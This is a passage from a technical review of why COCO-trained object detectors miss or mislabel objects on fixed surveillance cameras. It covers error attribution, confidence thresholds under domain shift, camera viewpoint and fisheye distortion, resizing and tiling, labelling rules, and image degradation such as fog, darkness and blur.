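TIDE examines only the final output. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) looks inside two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find the step at which each missed object was lost. RetinaNet has no proposal stage and treats every anchor as a candidate, so it has 163,206 candidates for a 640 by 480 image, compared with 1,000 proposals in Faster R-CNN.

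Their procedure starts with the boxes as they stand after the detector has corrected their position but before it removes duplicates. If at least one of these boxes has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the missed object, the scores show what went wrong:

- If such a box scores at least 0.3 for the right category, the detector had a correct detection and suppression removed it.
- If no such box does, but one scores at least 0.3 for some other category, the detector confused the classes.
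- If no category reaches 0.3, the detector took the object for background.

If no corrected box fits the object, the procedure checks the candidates from before the correction. Either one of them fit and the correction made it worse, or none of them fit.

A score below the threshold is therefore not a separate cause. A car that scores 0.25 and a car that scores 0.01 both count as background. The difference matters to the person running the camera, because a threshold of 0.2 would recover only the first car.

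Suppression causes a less obvious loss, because it can delete a correct box and keep one that fails the IoU test. For example, if a car is 100 pixels wide, a box 20 pixels off has an IoU of 0.67 with it, and a box 40 pixels off in the same direction has an IoU of 0.43. If the second box has the higher score, suppression keeps it and deletes the first, because the two boxes overlap each other with an IoU of 0.67.

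The table shows the share of missed objects due to each cause on COCO and on ExDark, a collection of web images taken in poor light. All the detectors were trained on COCO and used 50-layer backbones.

| Cause (per cent of missed objects) | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable candidate | 20.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Correction spoiled the box | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
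| Wrong class | 12.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Taken for background | 58.2 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| Correct box suppressed | 7.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

For most missed objects, the detector did produce a well-placed box but did not score it high enough. This is true even of many errors that look like bad placement in the output. TIDE put about 40 per cent of the missed objects on COCO in its two categories for badly placed boxes, but the correction step caused at most 2.5 per cent of the misses. More often, a better box existed but scored too low or was removed during suppression. Training such a detector to draw tighter boxes would therefore prevent few of its misses.

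The proportions varied with the images but hardly changed with larger backbones. On pictures of objects that a person turned in front of a humanoid robot, confusion between classes became the main cause of misses. Its share was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues attribute this to viewpoints that are rare in the training images. On pictures from robots underground, the detectors mistook the object for background in 83 to 95 per cent of misses. The underground detectors were trained on a separate set of images, so that result does not isolate the effect of moving away from COCO.

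*Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up study by Miller, Goode and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the training data the same and changed only the test images.

| Test images | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| COCO | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| ExDark, poor light | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| COD10K, camouflaged people and animals | 37.5% | 38.5% |
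| ObjectNet, odd positions and angles | 52.7% | 45.4% |

Miss rates are hard to compare across the collections because their categories differ. ExDark's miss rate looks no worse than COCO's, for instance, but ExDark has 12 categories instead of 80 and fewer small objects. The causes of the misses are more informative. Detectors mostly mistook camouflaged objects for background, as expected, while class confusion caused an unusually high share of the misses on ObjectNet's large, oddly placed objects.

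Object size affected the type of error in nearly all of the five datasets. Detectors more often missed small objects because they proposed no candidate box or adjusted the box badly, and large objects because they assigned the wrong class. If this pattern holds for street cameras, a two-stage detector will tend to propose no box for distant pedestrians and will more often misclassify vehicles close to the camera. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. The procedure also covers only anchor-based detectors, and Miller and colleagues leave anchor-free and DETR-type designs to later work.

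### How the mix changes under domain shift

In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer, real-time DETR-type detectors trained on clear daytime images. As the weather and lighting in the test images got gradually worse, the share of missed objects rose steadily. Confusion between classes stayed low, and the share of false positives among the reported boxes fell slightly.

To see why, the same group located the parts of an object that contributed most to a high-confidence detection. Covering or blurring those parts sharply lowered the confidence score, while doing the same to random areas of similar size barely changed it. The detectors relied on a few small details, so fog or noise that hides those details can make them miss an object that is still mostly visible.

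Misses also dominate some older comparisons. *PACF* (2025) applied TIDE to detectors trained on clear street scenes and tested in artificial fog. An existing adaptation method improved on the unadapted detector largely by missing fewer objects. Fog may have increased other kinds of error too, but misses were the most recoverable.

Other kinds of shift produce a different mix of errors, not just more misses. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater images, found both more missed objects and more false positives per object when visibility was poor. Greenish images had many misses, while bluish ones had fewer misses but more false positives.

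The detector's design may also affect which errors it makes. In example images from *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting landmines from drones and ground robots, RF-DETR and Faster R-CNN found more of the difficult targets than YOLO11 and YOLO-World did. Selected images don't measure error rates, so this is weak evidence for choosing a traffic detector.

Where errors occur in the image matters more directly for a camera with a constant view. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) plotted the hits and misses from many frames on a single picture of the scene. The drones that every tested detector missed were mostly along one building façade, while drones against open sky or water were easier to find. An overall miss rate would not distinguish a detector that misses 10 per cent of objects everywhere from one that misses nearly everything in front of a particular wall,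 which is a more serious problem.

The missing breakdown for fixed cameras could be produced from existing data, since Scenes100 has labelled frames and TIDE needs only these and a detector's boxes. The earlier comparison of AP and AP50 suggested that looser boxes alone did not cause the drop in accuracy there, but it cannot separate misses from false positives. Deshmukh and colleagues complain of the same gap in research on domain shift generally, where most papers report mAP but few report how many objects had a suitable candidate or how reliable the scores were.

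### Choosing a threshold when scores shift

Many of these misses and false positives depend on the threshold, and a threshold that works on COCO can work poorly on a new camera. Suppose ten objects in a benchmark receive scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.41, and five background patches receive 0.62, 0.47, 0.37, 0.31 and 0.21. A threshold of 0.5 gives one miss and one false positive. The table shows what happens when the scores fall by 0.2 on a new camera.

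| Situation | Threshold | Missed objects | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All scores fall by 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| All scores fall by 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the objects' scores fall by 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the objects' scores fall by 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 | 3 |

When all confidence scores fall together, the boxes keep their order, so AP does not change and a lower threshold restores the old result. When only the objects' scores fall, some drop below the scores of background patches. Detecting those objects again then adds false positives, which is a real loss of accuracy. An installer who looks only at misses at the old threshold cannot tell the two cases apart.

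*RT-SDGOD* reports many more misses and slightly fewer false positives, as would be expected if confidence scores fell while the threshold stayed the same. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed objects, but the error rates alone do not show how many it would recover or how many false positives it would add.

Lowering the detection threshold to recover missed objects can produce many false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran a COCO-trained YOLOv8x on road images without retraining it. They chose a threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36 per cent. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a second collection, of fog, rain, snow and sand, a separate threshold for each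 kind of weather met the same limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. These preliminary results from road images suggest that adjusting the threshold may be enough in fog but not at night.

What counts as a good threshold depends on what each error costs. Taylor and colleagues express this with a number λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that a box is a real object. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − p, for a possible false alarm, and dropping it has an expected cost of λp, for a possible miss. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when λp ≥ 1 − p, which means

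p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

Someone who would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with at least a 0.2 probability of being correct. For someone who minds both errors equally, the threshold is 0.5.

The rule works only if confidence scores are real probabilities, and often they aren't. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that domain shift often breaks calibration, so a detector may give high scores to wrong boxes and low scores to correct ones. The calibration error can also differ between categories, object sizes and parts of the image, so a single threshold may be too strict for the shaded side of a street and too lenient for the sunny side.

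Recalibrating on the original data does not solve this. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which covers neural networks in general, shows that calibration methods for new domains overestimate accuracy there when they rely on the original data. For detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words, scores also depend on the wording. According to *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant images, such a detector may give the same object a score of 0.78 with one description and 0.15 with another, so changing the wording means choosing the threshold again.

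The more reliable way is to choose the threshold on labelled images from the camera itself. Taylor and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control, which adds a safety margin for small samples. Let n be the number of labelled images, R the average share of objects missed in them, and α the share of misses the user will tolerate. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(n × R + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

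To keep the expected share of misses in a new image within a limit of 20 per cent, the detector may miss at most 19.2 per cent in a labelled sample of 100 images, or 16 per cent in a sample of 20. This assumes that the new image comes from the same conditions as the sample, so a sample from one sunny afternoon doesn't support the same conclusion for the following night.

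## How do viewpoint, object size and category definitions cause errors?

A better threshold helps only if the detector scores real objects higher than most of the background. A COCO-trained detector can fail at this almost completely when people are seen from above. *TagMe* (He, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) ran a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on aerial video and measured an AP of 5.9 for people. After further training on aerial footage, the detector reached 71.1. The people were visible enough to detect, but the original detector had not learned what they look like from that angle and at that size.

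### Cameras that look down

People usually take photographs from about eye level, while a security camera may hang several metres up. A rough calculation shows what this does to an object's outline. Suppose a distant camera looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, and treat the object as a box with height h and depth d. Its height in the picture is then proportional to

h · cos θ + d · sin θ

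while its width stays the same. The table uses a person 1.75 m tall, 0.5 m wide and 0.3 m deep, and a car seen from the side that is 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high.

| Angle below horizontal | Person, height ÷ width | Car, height ÷ width |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.5 | 0.33 |
| 45° | 2.9 | 0.52 |
| 60° | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| 90° | 0.6 | 0.40 |

As the camera looks down more steeply, a person's outline changes far more than a car's, mostly at the steepest angles. The visible parts of both also change, as the car's roof replaces its doors and wheels, and the person's head and shoulders hide the legs.

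A single camera covers many of these angles. If it is mounted 6 m up a pole, it views the feet of a person 20 m from the pole at about 17 degrees below horizontal, and at about 72 degrees when the person is 2 m from the pole. A detector may therefore find a pedestrian across the street and lose them as they approach the camera.

In *Viewpoint Adaptation for Rigid Object Detection*, Wang, Morton and colleagues (2017) tried to correct for differences in viewpoint with geometry. They treated a person as a flat upright cut-out and used the camera's known position to adjust two older detectors for each spot in the image. This helped substantially in a video with strong perspective, but in one with mild perspective it helped less and, at some settings, made the results worse. The flat cut-out also became less accurate as the camera moved higher.

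Recent detectors still miss many people in such views. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that YOLOv8m-Pose, a YOLO model that also marks body joints, found 43 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in one elevated video and 26 per cent in another, with an input size of 1280 pixels. In a third view, from almost directly overhead, it found 9 per cent, though that figure comes from only six frames. At the usual input size of 640 pixels, no model produced more than five detections across four frames of any scene, although one frame had 18 labelled pedestrians. The main problem was missed pedestrians rather than badly placed boxes.

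Raising a camera changes the viewing angle and also makes objects smaller, and most comparisons don't separate the two effects. In drone footage from *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), the best COCO-trained set-up ranked a walking person among its top 16 locations in 88.5 per cent of samples at a height of 9 m, but in only 12.5 to 17.9 per cent at 60 m and higher. *TDBench* (2025) used a simulator to place cameras 5 to 150 m above identical scenes, and accuracy also generally fell with height. It tested models that answer questions about pictures, so its figures do not transfer directly to detectors.

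Training for both viewpoints does not remove the difference. *CrossVL* (2026) tested methods designed for both ground and aerial views on the MAVREC dataset, which contains both. On the MAVREC test set, one method scored 9.3 points lower on aerial views than on ground views, and another scored 12.6 points lower. Part of the loss therefore probably occurs because objects in aerial images are smaller and show less detail, which makes them harder to detect. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes a huge drop when detectors trained on ground-level images run on aerial ones, but it compares separate datasets, which differ in more than viewpoint.

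*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) simulated camera heights from 1.5 to 7.5 m and a full range of tilts over a road 40 feet wide. Sensitivity was highest, at 90.6 per cent, with the camera 1.5 m up and tilted 80 degrees downward. Even at that tilt, a wide-angle lens at that height captures people from the side. Sensitivity declined above 5 m as objects appeared smaller. But a camera at 1.5 m is easy to block or damage, and the simulated results varied little between 2 and 3.5 m.

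Much of this evidence comes from drones, which move and fly higher than a camera on a lamp post. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) is closer to fixed-camera video, with 13,314 labelled images from high-mounted cameras at one New York intersection, taken over several years and in different seasons.

### Wide-angle and fisheye lenses

A fisheye lens fits a very wide view into one image by bending it, so straight lines curve, upright people lean, and objects near the edge shrink. *A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (Owor, Asamoah and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors perform worst near the image border because distortion is strong and resolution uneven there.

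*FUSEye* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 COCO-trained YOLO models, from YOLOv8 to YOLO26, on images from a fisheye camera at a car's right-hand mirror. AP50 over cars, people and buses ranged from only 5.1 to 14.8. Bigger models hardly helped beyond a certain size, and the largest models of the five families all scored between 12.7 and 14.8. Training the largest YOLO26 on images from the car's other three fisheye cameras raised its AP50 from 14.8 to 31.6.

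That gain shows how much the detector could learn about these images. Its score after training is still low, so much of the difficulty comes from the images or their labels. The cameras also moved with the car and sat much lower than a traffic camera, so the result is better evidence about lenses than about mounting height.

A fisheye camera on a ceiling combines both problems. The survey *Applications of Deep Learning for Top-View Omnidirectional Imaging* (2023) notes that a person directly below such a camera looks different from people in ordinary perspective images. One older system it covers converts each fisheye image into 94 overlapping ordinary views and runs an unchanged YOLOv2 on all of them. Another approach trains YOLOv2 on COCO images rotated to random angles, because people in an overhead view can appear at any angle.

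### What resizing does to a pedestrian

Fitting a 1920 by 1080 frame into 640 by 640 pixels shrinks its width to a third. Padding (as in YOLO11) shrinks the height by the same factor, while stretching (as in RF-DETR) shrinks it only to 0.59 of the original. The table shows the effect of both methods on one pedestrian.

| | Original | Padded | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × height, pixels | 30 × 90 | 10 × 30 | 10 × 53 |
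| Area, pixels | 2,700 | 300 | 533 |
| Height ÷ width | 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Cells in a grid with 8-pixel spacing | | 1.25 × 3.75 | 1.25 × 6.7 |
| Cells in a grid with 16-pixel spacing | | 0.6 × 1.9 | 0.6 × 3.3 |

This pedestrian counts as medium-sized in the original frame but is small in the image the detector receives. Even on the finest grid, it is barely wider than one cell. The numbers in that cell are computed from a patch wider than the cell, so they mix the person with the pavement on both sides. Two people whose centres are less than 24 pixels apart in the original frame can fall in the same column of cells, which makes them harder to tell apart.

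At the padded size, a box only four pixels too far to one side already fails the usual IoU limit of 0.5.

Stretching keeps more of the picture's vertical detail than padding does, but it distorts shapes. A car 90 pixels wide and 60 tall becomes 30 wide and 36 tall. Training on stretched photographs exposes a detector to some of this distortion, but usually less. Fitting a 640 by 480 photograph into a square makes objects 1.33 times taller relative to their width, compared with 1.78 times for a widescreen frame. Padding is therefore not always worse, and Justad found that switching a trained model from one method to the other can reduce accuracy.

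In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested YOLO models trained on drone images from VisDrone to find the object size at which detection breaks down. Detection depended on an object's size in the detector's input, whatever resolution they chose, and the detectors found almost nothing below about 6 pixels. If size means the square root of the box's area, as elsewhere in the paper, the limit for a pedestrian of the same shape is about 3.5 by 10 input pixels. With padding, this corresponds to a person 31 pixels tall in the original frame. A COCO-trained detector may fail at larger sizes, since it has not trained on such small people seen from above.

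Low resolution explains only part of why detectors miss small objects. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell by only 0.03. Recall was another 0.09 lower for objects that were already small, even at the same apparent size, probably because they are more often crowded or partly hidden, which a larger input will not fix.

### Cutting the frame into tiles

A program can cut the frame into overlapping tiles instead of shrinking it, run the detector on each tile, and map the boxes back to the full frame. With 640 by 640 tiles, the pedestrian stays 30 by 90 pixels and covers about 4 by 11 cells of the finest grid.

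Tiling also takes more computation. If neighbouring tiles overlap by at least 128 pixels, a 1920 by 1080 frame needs four columns and two rows of tiles. Adding one pass over the whole frame makes nine passes instead of one. Each pass produces its own candidate detections, so YOLO26's dense output would contain 75,600 candidates instead of 8,400, with more chances for a false positive.

Tiles also split objects. For example, if a bus 400 pixels long starts 400 pixels from the left edge of the frame, the first tile contains its first 240 pixels and the second its last 288. The boxes around these two pieces have an IoU of 128/400, or 0.32, so ordinary suppression keeps both and the detector reports two buses. A whole-frame pass can prevent this if its box around the full bus scores highest, because that box overlaps both smaller boxes enough for suppression to delete them.

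Another remedy is to divide the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of by the combined area. The two pieces then score 128/240, or 0.53, and one is deleted. The same rule can also delete a small car's correct box if it lies mostly inside a larger car's box.

*Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022), which introduced the popular tiling method SAHI, reported AP gains of up to 6.8 per cent without retraining. Becker and colleagues point out that studies of tiling usually compare it with whole images at a low resolution, so the gain may come simply from enlarging the objects. They tested this by training detectors at higher resolutions. The table gives their results for a small YOLOv10 model on VisDrone.

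| Method | AP, validation | AP, held-out test | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at 2048 pixels | 38.5 | 33.5 | 9.6 |
| Whole image at 2560 pixels | 39.5 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| 2048 pixels plus tiles, ordinary merging | 38.9 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| 2048 pixels plus tiles, improved merging | 40.7 | 35.3 | 77.3 |

Tiles with ordinary merging took five times as long as the 2048-pixel image alone and gained practically nothing. The improved method combines the detector's raw outputs before it settles on boxes, and gives less weight to predictions near a tile's border. Across an overlap of width Δ, a prediction at distance d from the border gets the weight

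sin²(π/2 · d/Δ)

A tile's weight is 0 at its border, 0.5 halfway across the overlap and 1 at the far side of the overlap, and the weights of overlapping tiles add up to 1. A fragment of a bus cut off at the border therefore counts for little. The method needs scores from every grid position, so it does not work directly with DETR-type detectors.

On DOTA, a collection of aerial images several thousand pixels wide, tiling raised the same model's AP50 from 65.5 to 68.5 with ordinary merging and to 71.0 with the improved merging. An ordinary HD camera is closer to VisDrone, whose typical image is about 1,360 pixels wide, so a larger input is probably better to try first. Becker and colleagues trained their detectors at the larger sizes, which the owner of a ready-made detector usually cannot do. But they cite a similar result for YOLOv8 models trained at 640 pixels and run at up to 1536, and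 Zhang and Hoai's detectors also improved without retraining when the frames were doubled in size.

Enlarging every object can improve detection of small ones but worsen detection of large ones. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* used a drone to test a YOLO11 model trained on other aerial images. At a height of 117 m, the model ranked the walking person among its top 16 locations in 1.8 per cent of samples with the whole frame at 640 pixels and in 91.7 per cent with tiles. At 9 m, the figures were 69.2 per cent for the whole frame and 3.8 per cent for tiles, probably because the enlarged person was bigger than anyone in the model's training images. Tiling also took 24 passes per frame. In Su and colleagues' fisheye images, adding four overlapping crops raised AP for people from 16.3 to 18.5 but lowered it for cars from 15.6 to 13.6, perhaps because the crops cut through nearby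 cars.

Distant objects always appear in the same part of a fixed camera's picture, so an installer can compromise by running the detector once on the whole frame and placing tiles only over the far end of the street. Rivas and colleagues go further and crop the regions where something has moved, so the model that labels their training images can use its full resolution on those regions.

### Still photographs and video frames

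Benchmarks and camera footage also differ in ways other than viewpoint and object size. In *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection*, Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid (2016) tried to separate the causes of the gap between photographs and video. They collected examples of ten kinds of moving object from PASCAL VOC photographs and YouTube videos, trained one detector on each source, and tested both on photographs. Then they made the two training sets more alike, one factor at a time. The table shows the gap for R-CNN, an ancestor of Faster R-CNN.

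| Factor | How they equalised it | Gap left, AP points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with automatic boxes on the video | | 27.3 | |
| Accuracy of the training boxes | people drew the boxes on the video frames too | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Variety of appearance | one sample from each group of near-identical ones, and equally many photographs | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| Image quality | motion blur on the photographs until they were as soft as the video | 6.3 | 8.7 |
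| Types of view and pose | only samples with a close match in the other set | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The variety step accounts for repetition in video. About half of the video samples were near-repeats, while 97 per cent of the photographs were unique. The last step removed examples such as horses jumping over hurdles, which appeared only in the photographs.

The gap narrowed mostly because the detector trained on photographs fell from 47.5 to 32.1 AP, while the one trained on hand-labelled video rose only from 29.0 to 30.1. These reductions in the gap therefore don't measure how much a detector could improve. The order of the steps may also affect how much each one appears to explain, as it did with older error-analysis tools.

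The reverse test, with video as the target, is more relevant to fixed cameras. In that test, the detector trained on photographs started only about 3 points behind the one trained on hand-labelled video. Removing variety from the photographs and blurring them widened the gap to 8.4 points, because both steps degraded the photographs without making them a better match for the video. Only matching the types of view and pose helped, cutting the gap to 1.5 points. Matching how objects will appear to the camera therefore mattered more than making the photographs look like video.

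A second pair of datasets, with about 13,000 training samples each, again ended with gaps below 1.5 points. But equalising variety made no difference when video was the source and photographs were the target, apparently because enough photographs remained. The share of the gap due to each factor therefore depends on the data.

Some of this may have changed since then. R-CNN got its candidate boxes from a separate program and its features from a network trained to classify whole images. Kalogeiton and colleagues deliberately did not retrain that network for detection. Current detectors learn these steps together, from far more boxes. Errors in automatic boxes do not affect a detector trained on COCO's human labels, but they matter again when the training boxes are generated automatically from a camera's own footage.

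The biggest reservation is that Kalogeiton and colleagues could not test the effect of size or framing, because in both datasets objects filled about a quarter of the picture and about a third of them were cut off by its edge. YouTube users also tend to follow their subject with the camera, while a fixed street camera often records pedestrians at a distance. The four factors might therefore explain less of the gap in street footage, even though only 2 points remained at the end of the study.

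### When COCO lacks the category

COCO has categories for bicycles and people but none for cyclists. He and colleagues wanted to find cyclists in video from a surveillance camera, so they had to use YOLOv3's bicycle boxes, which gave an AP of 38.7. They then trained the detector on other clips from the same camera, with boxes that a program had derived from the rider's GPS track, and AP rose to 93.1. Training it on human labels instead gave an AP of 95.6.

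A bicycle box that is correct under COCO's rules can still fail when matched to a cyclist box, which also encloses the rider. If the bicycle is 1 m tall, the top of the rider's head is 1.7 m above the ground and both boxes have the same width, their IoU is 1/1.7, or 0.59, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the bicycle box is a fifth narrower, IoU falls to 0.47, so the cyclist counts as missed and the box as a false positive. Detecting a parked bicycle adds another false positive.

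The missing category probably explains only part of the 54-point gain. Training also adapted the detector to the camera's view, and the detector may have missed some bicycles outright beforehand. Merging each overlapping pair of person and bicycle boxes into a cyclist box would show how much of the loss comes from the category definition alone, but He et al. report no such test. Merging would also introduce errors, because it would label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist.

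### Errors that come from the labels

Even where two datasets share a category, people may have labelled it by different rules.

Datasets differ in how they label and score crowds. COCO's annotators marked roughly the first ten to fifteen objects of a kind in a crowded image and outlined the rest as one group, which the scoring program treats separately. VisDrone marks areas to ignore, and its scoring program removes labels and detections that lie mostly inside them. If a dataset had a box around every person, each undetected person in the same crowd would count as a miss.

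Some benchmarks don't score detectors on very small or unclear objects. DOTA's official scoring ignores objects marked as difficult, including everything under 8 pixels. When Becker and colleagues counted these objects, the advantage of their tiling method over a single pass grew from 5.5 to 6.3 points for one detector, with no change to the detector. PASCAL VOC also leaves out objects marked as difficult, such as very dark or heavily hidden ones.

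A traffic counter may need to detect only moving cars. If its labels include five moving cars but omit twenty parked ones, a detector that finds all 25 has a precision of 20 per cent.

**Partly hidden objects.** Annotators box only the visible part of a person in some datasets and the estimated whole body in others. If a car hides the lower 50 pixels of a pedestrian 90 pixels tall, the two boxes have an IoU of 40/90, or 0.44. This is below the usual matching threshold of 0.5, so a box that is correct under one rule counts as wrong under the other.

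In an overhead fisheye view, a person's body may lie diagonally across the picture. If the person measures 30 by 90 pixels and lies at 45 degrees, an upright box around them covers 7,200 pixels and a tilted box covers 2,700, so the IoU between the two boxes is 0.375. Even tilted boxes can differ, because several angles may fit the same person equally well. *RAPiD* (2020), which presents a detector for such images, therefore reports only AP50.

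Scoring the same detector boxes several times, changing one rule each time, can help separate these cases from real errors. If the false positives disappear once someone labels the parked cars, those detections were correct. If a pedestrian has no box even with a low score threshold and a loose IoU limit, the detector has missed that person. Loosening the IoU limit needs more care because it also accepts badly placed boxes, so it helps to look at the images as well.

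A labelling disagreement can still matter to the camera's owner. For example, if a detector correctly detects every parked bicycle, someone using it to count cyclists will get the wrong number. They need either a different rule for turning boxes into counts or a detector trained to detect cyclists.

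## How do darkness, weather, blur and compression cause errors?

Poor image quality can cause a detector to make errors even when the viewpoint is familiar and the labels agree. Darkness, fog, motion and compression remove edges and texture, and noise adds detail that isn't in the scene. Most often, the detector misses an object rather than giving it the wrong category. *VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector trained on clear daytime images from cars had an AP50 of 68.1 on a clear day and 18.3 in rain at night.

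### From the scene to the detector

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort image faults by origin: the surroundings, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, or transmission. Origin matters because faults that look alike can behave differently. For example, a badly focused lens blurs everything at a given distance, while a long exposure on a fixed camera blurs only what moves.

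Fog is a fault of the surroundings, and it gets worse with distance. The share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera from a distance d is

e^(−βd)

where β is the density of the fog. In thick fog with β = 0.02 per metre, a person 20 m away keeps 67 per cent of their contrast, and a person 100 m away keeps only 14 per cent. Distant pedestrians, who already cover few pixels, therefore fade first.

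In the dark, the sensor receives little light, so the image is noisy. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the number varies randomly by about √N, so the relative noise is about 1/√N. With 10,000 photons the noise is 1 per cent of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10 per cent. The camera can amplify the signal, but this also amplifies the noise. Many cameras then smooth the picture, which removes real texture along with some of the noise.

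The camera can also expose each frame for longer, which gathers more light but smears moving objects. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second. If the car is 4.5 m long and spans 90 pixels, the smear is about 9 pixels long. A pedestrian at the same distance moves only about one pixel in that time and stays fairly sharp. An exposure of 1/500 of a second would cut the car's smear to about half a pixel, but the sensor would get a seventeenth of the light and the relative noise would be four times as high.

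Security cameras that switch to infrared at night move a filter out of the way and light the scene with infrared lamps. Clothes that look dark by day may then look pale. The lamps also light the scene unevenly, since a person 40 m away receives a sixteenth as much light as a person 10 m away.

*WiSE-OD* (2025) tested Faster R-CNN and two other detectors on infrared images with added faults. Loss of contrast appeared to harm detection more than it does in colour images, probably because infrared images already have little contrast. Some of the images came from thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light, so the result may not hold for a camera with infrared lamps.

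### The COCO-C test

To compare such faults under controlled conditions, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, added artificial ones to COCO's validation images. The resulting test, COCO-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
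- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. The test does not allow training on these corruptions, because it is meant to show how detectors handle faults they were not trained on.

If P(c, s) is the AP for corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

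mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Dividing mPC by the AP on the original images gives the share of accuracy that a detector keeps. The table shows some of the 2019 results.

| Detector | AP, original images | AP, corrupted images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
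| Faster R-CNN, largest ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, largest ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

Most of these detectors lost about half their accuracy. A larger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP by 5.0 points on the original images and by 5.2 on the corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, which keeps the small backbone but refines its boxes several times, gained 4.1 points on the original images and only 1.9 on the corrupted ones. Later stages apparently can't recover much once the backbone's features are poor. Hybrid Task Cascade combined a larger backbone with better later stages and extra training data, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

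Small objects probably made the loss worse. A Faster R-CNN trained and tested on Cityscapes, which consists of street images taken from a car, kept only 33.4 per cent of its AP. The figure was 60.4 per cent on the simpler images of PASCAL VOC, although that test used the more tolerant AP50. A street camera's view is closer to Cityscapes in object size.

How much a corruption changed the pixels was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. Fog and brightness alter nearly every pixel but leave the local structure mostly intact. Impulse noise changes few pixels, yet it reduced accuracy drastically. Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for detectors to perform better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. A technician who judges a night image by how different it looks from the daytime one may therefore misidentify the fault that is causing errors.

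### What newer detectors do on corrupted images

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four newer detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, on COCO images with mixed corruptions. All four lost accuracy steadily as the corruptions became more severe.

YOLO-World, which finds objects from a description in words, had an AP close to zero on COCO-C under severe noise and severe pixelation, according to *VLOD-TTA* (2025). *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that YOLO models trained on COCO handled changes in lighting fairly well, but noise and strong blur less well. Models trained on a small set of tool images handled blur better; the tools kept their overall shape and colour when blurred, and the scenes were simpler.

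Poor image quality also hurts detectors more in crowded scenes. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested several word-guided detectors and found them very robust in images with fewer than three objects. Robustness fell as the number of objects rose, then levelled off at around ten objects. Corruption had less effect on the detection of larger objects, and the frequency of a category made little difference. Many street cameras show more than ten small objects at once, so a detector could lose a larger share of its accuracy on their footage than its average on COCO-C suggests.

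### Video compression

Nearly every networked camera compresses its video. Uncompressed video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second needs about 1,500 megabits per second, and each camera on a surveillance network may have only one or two.

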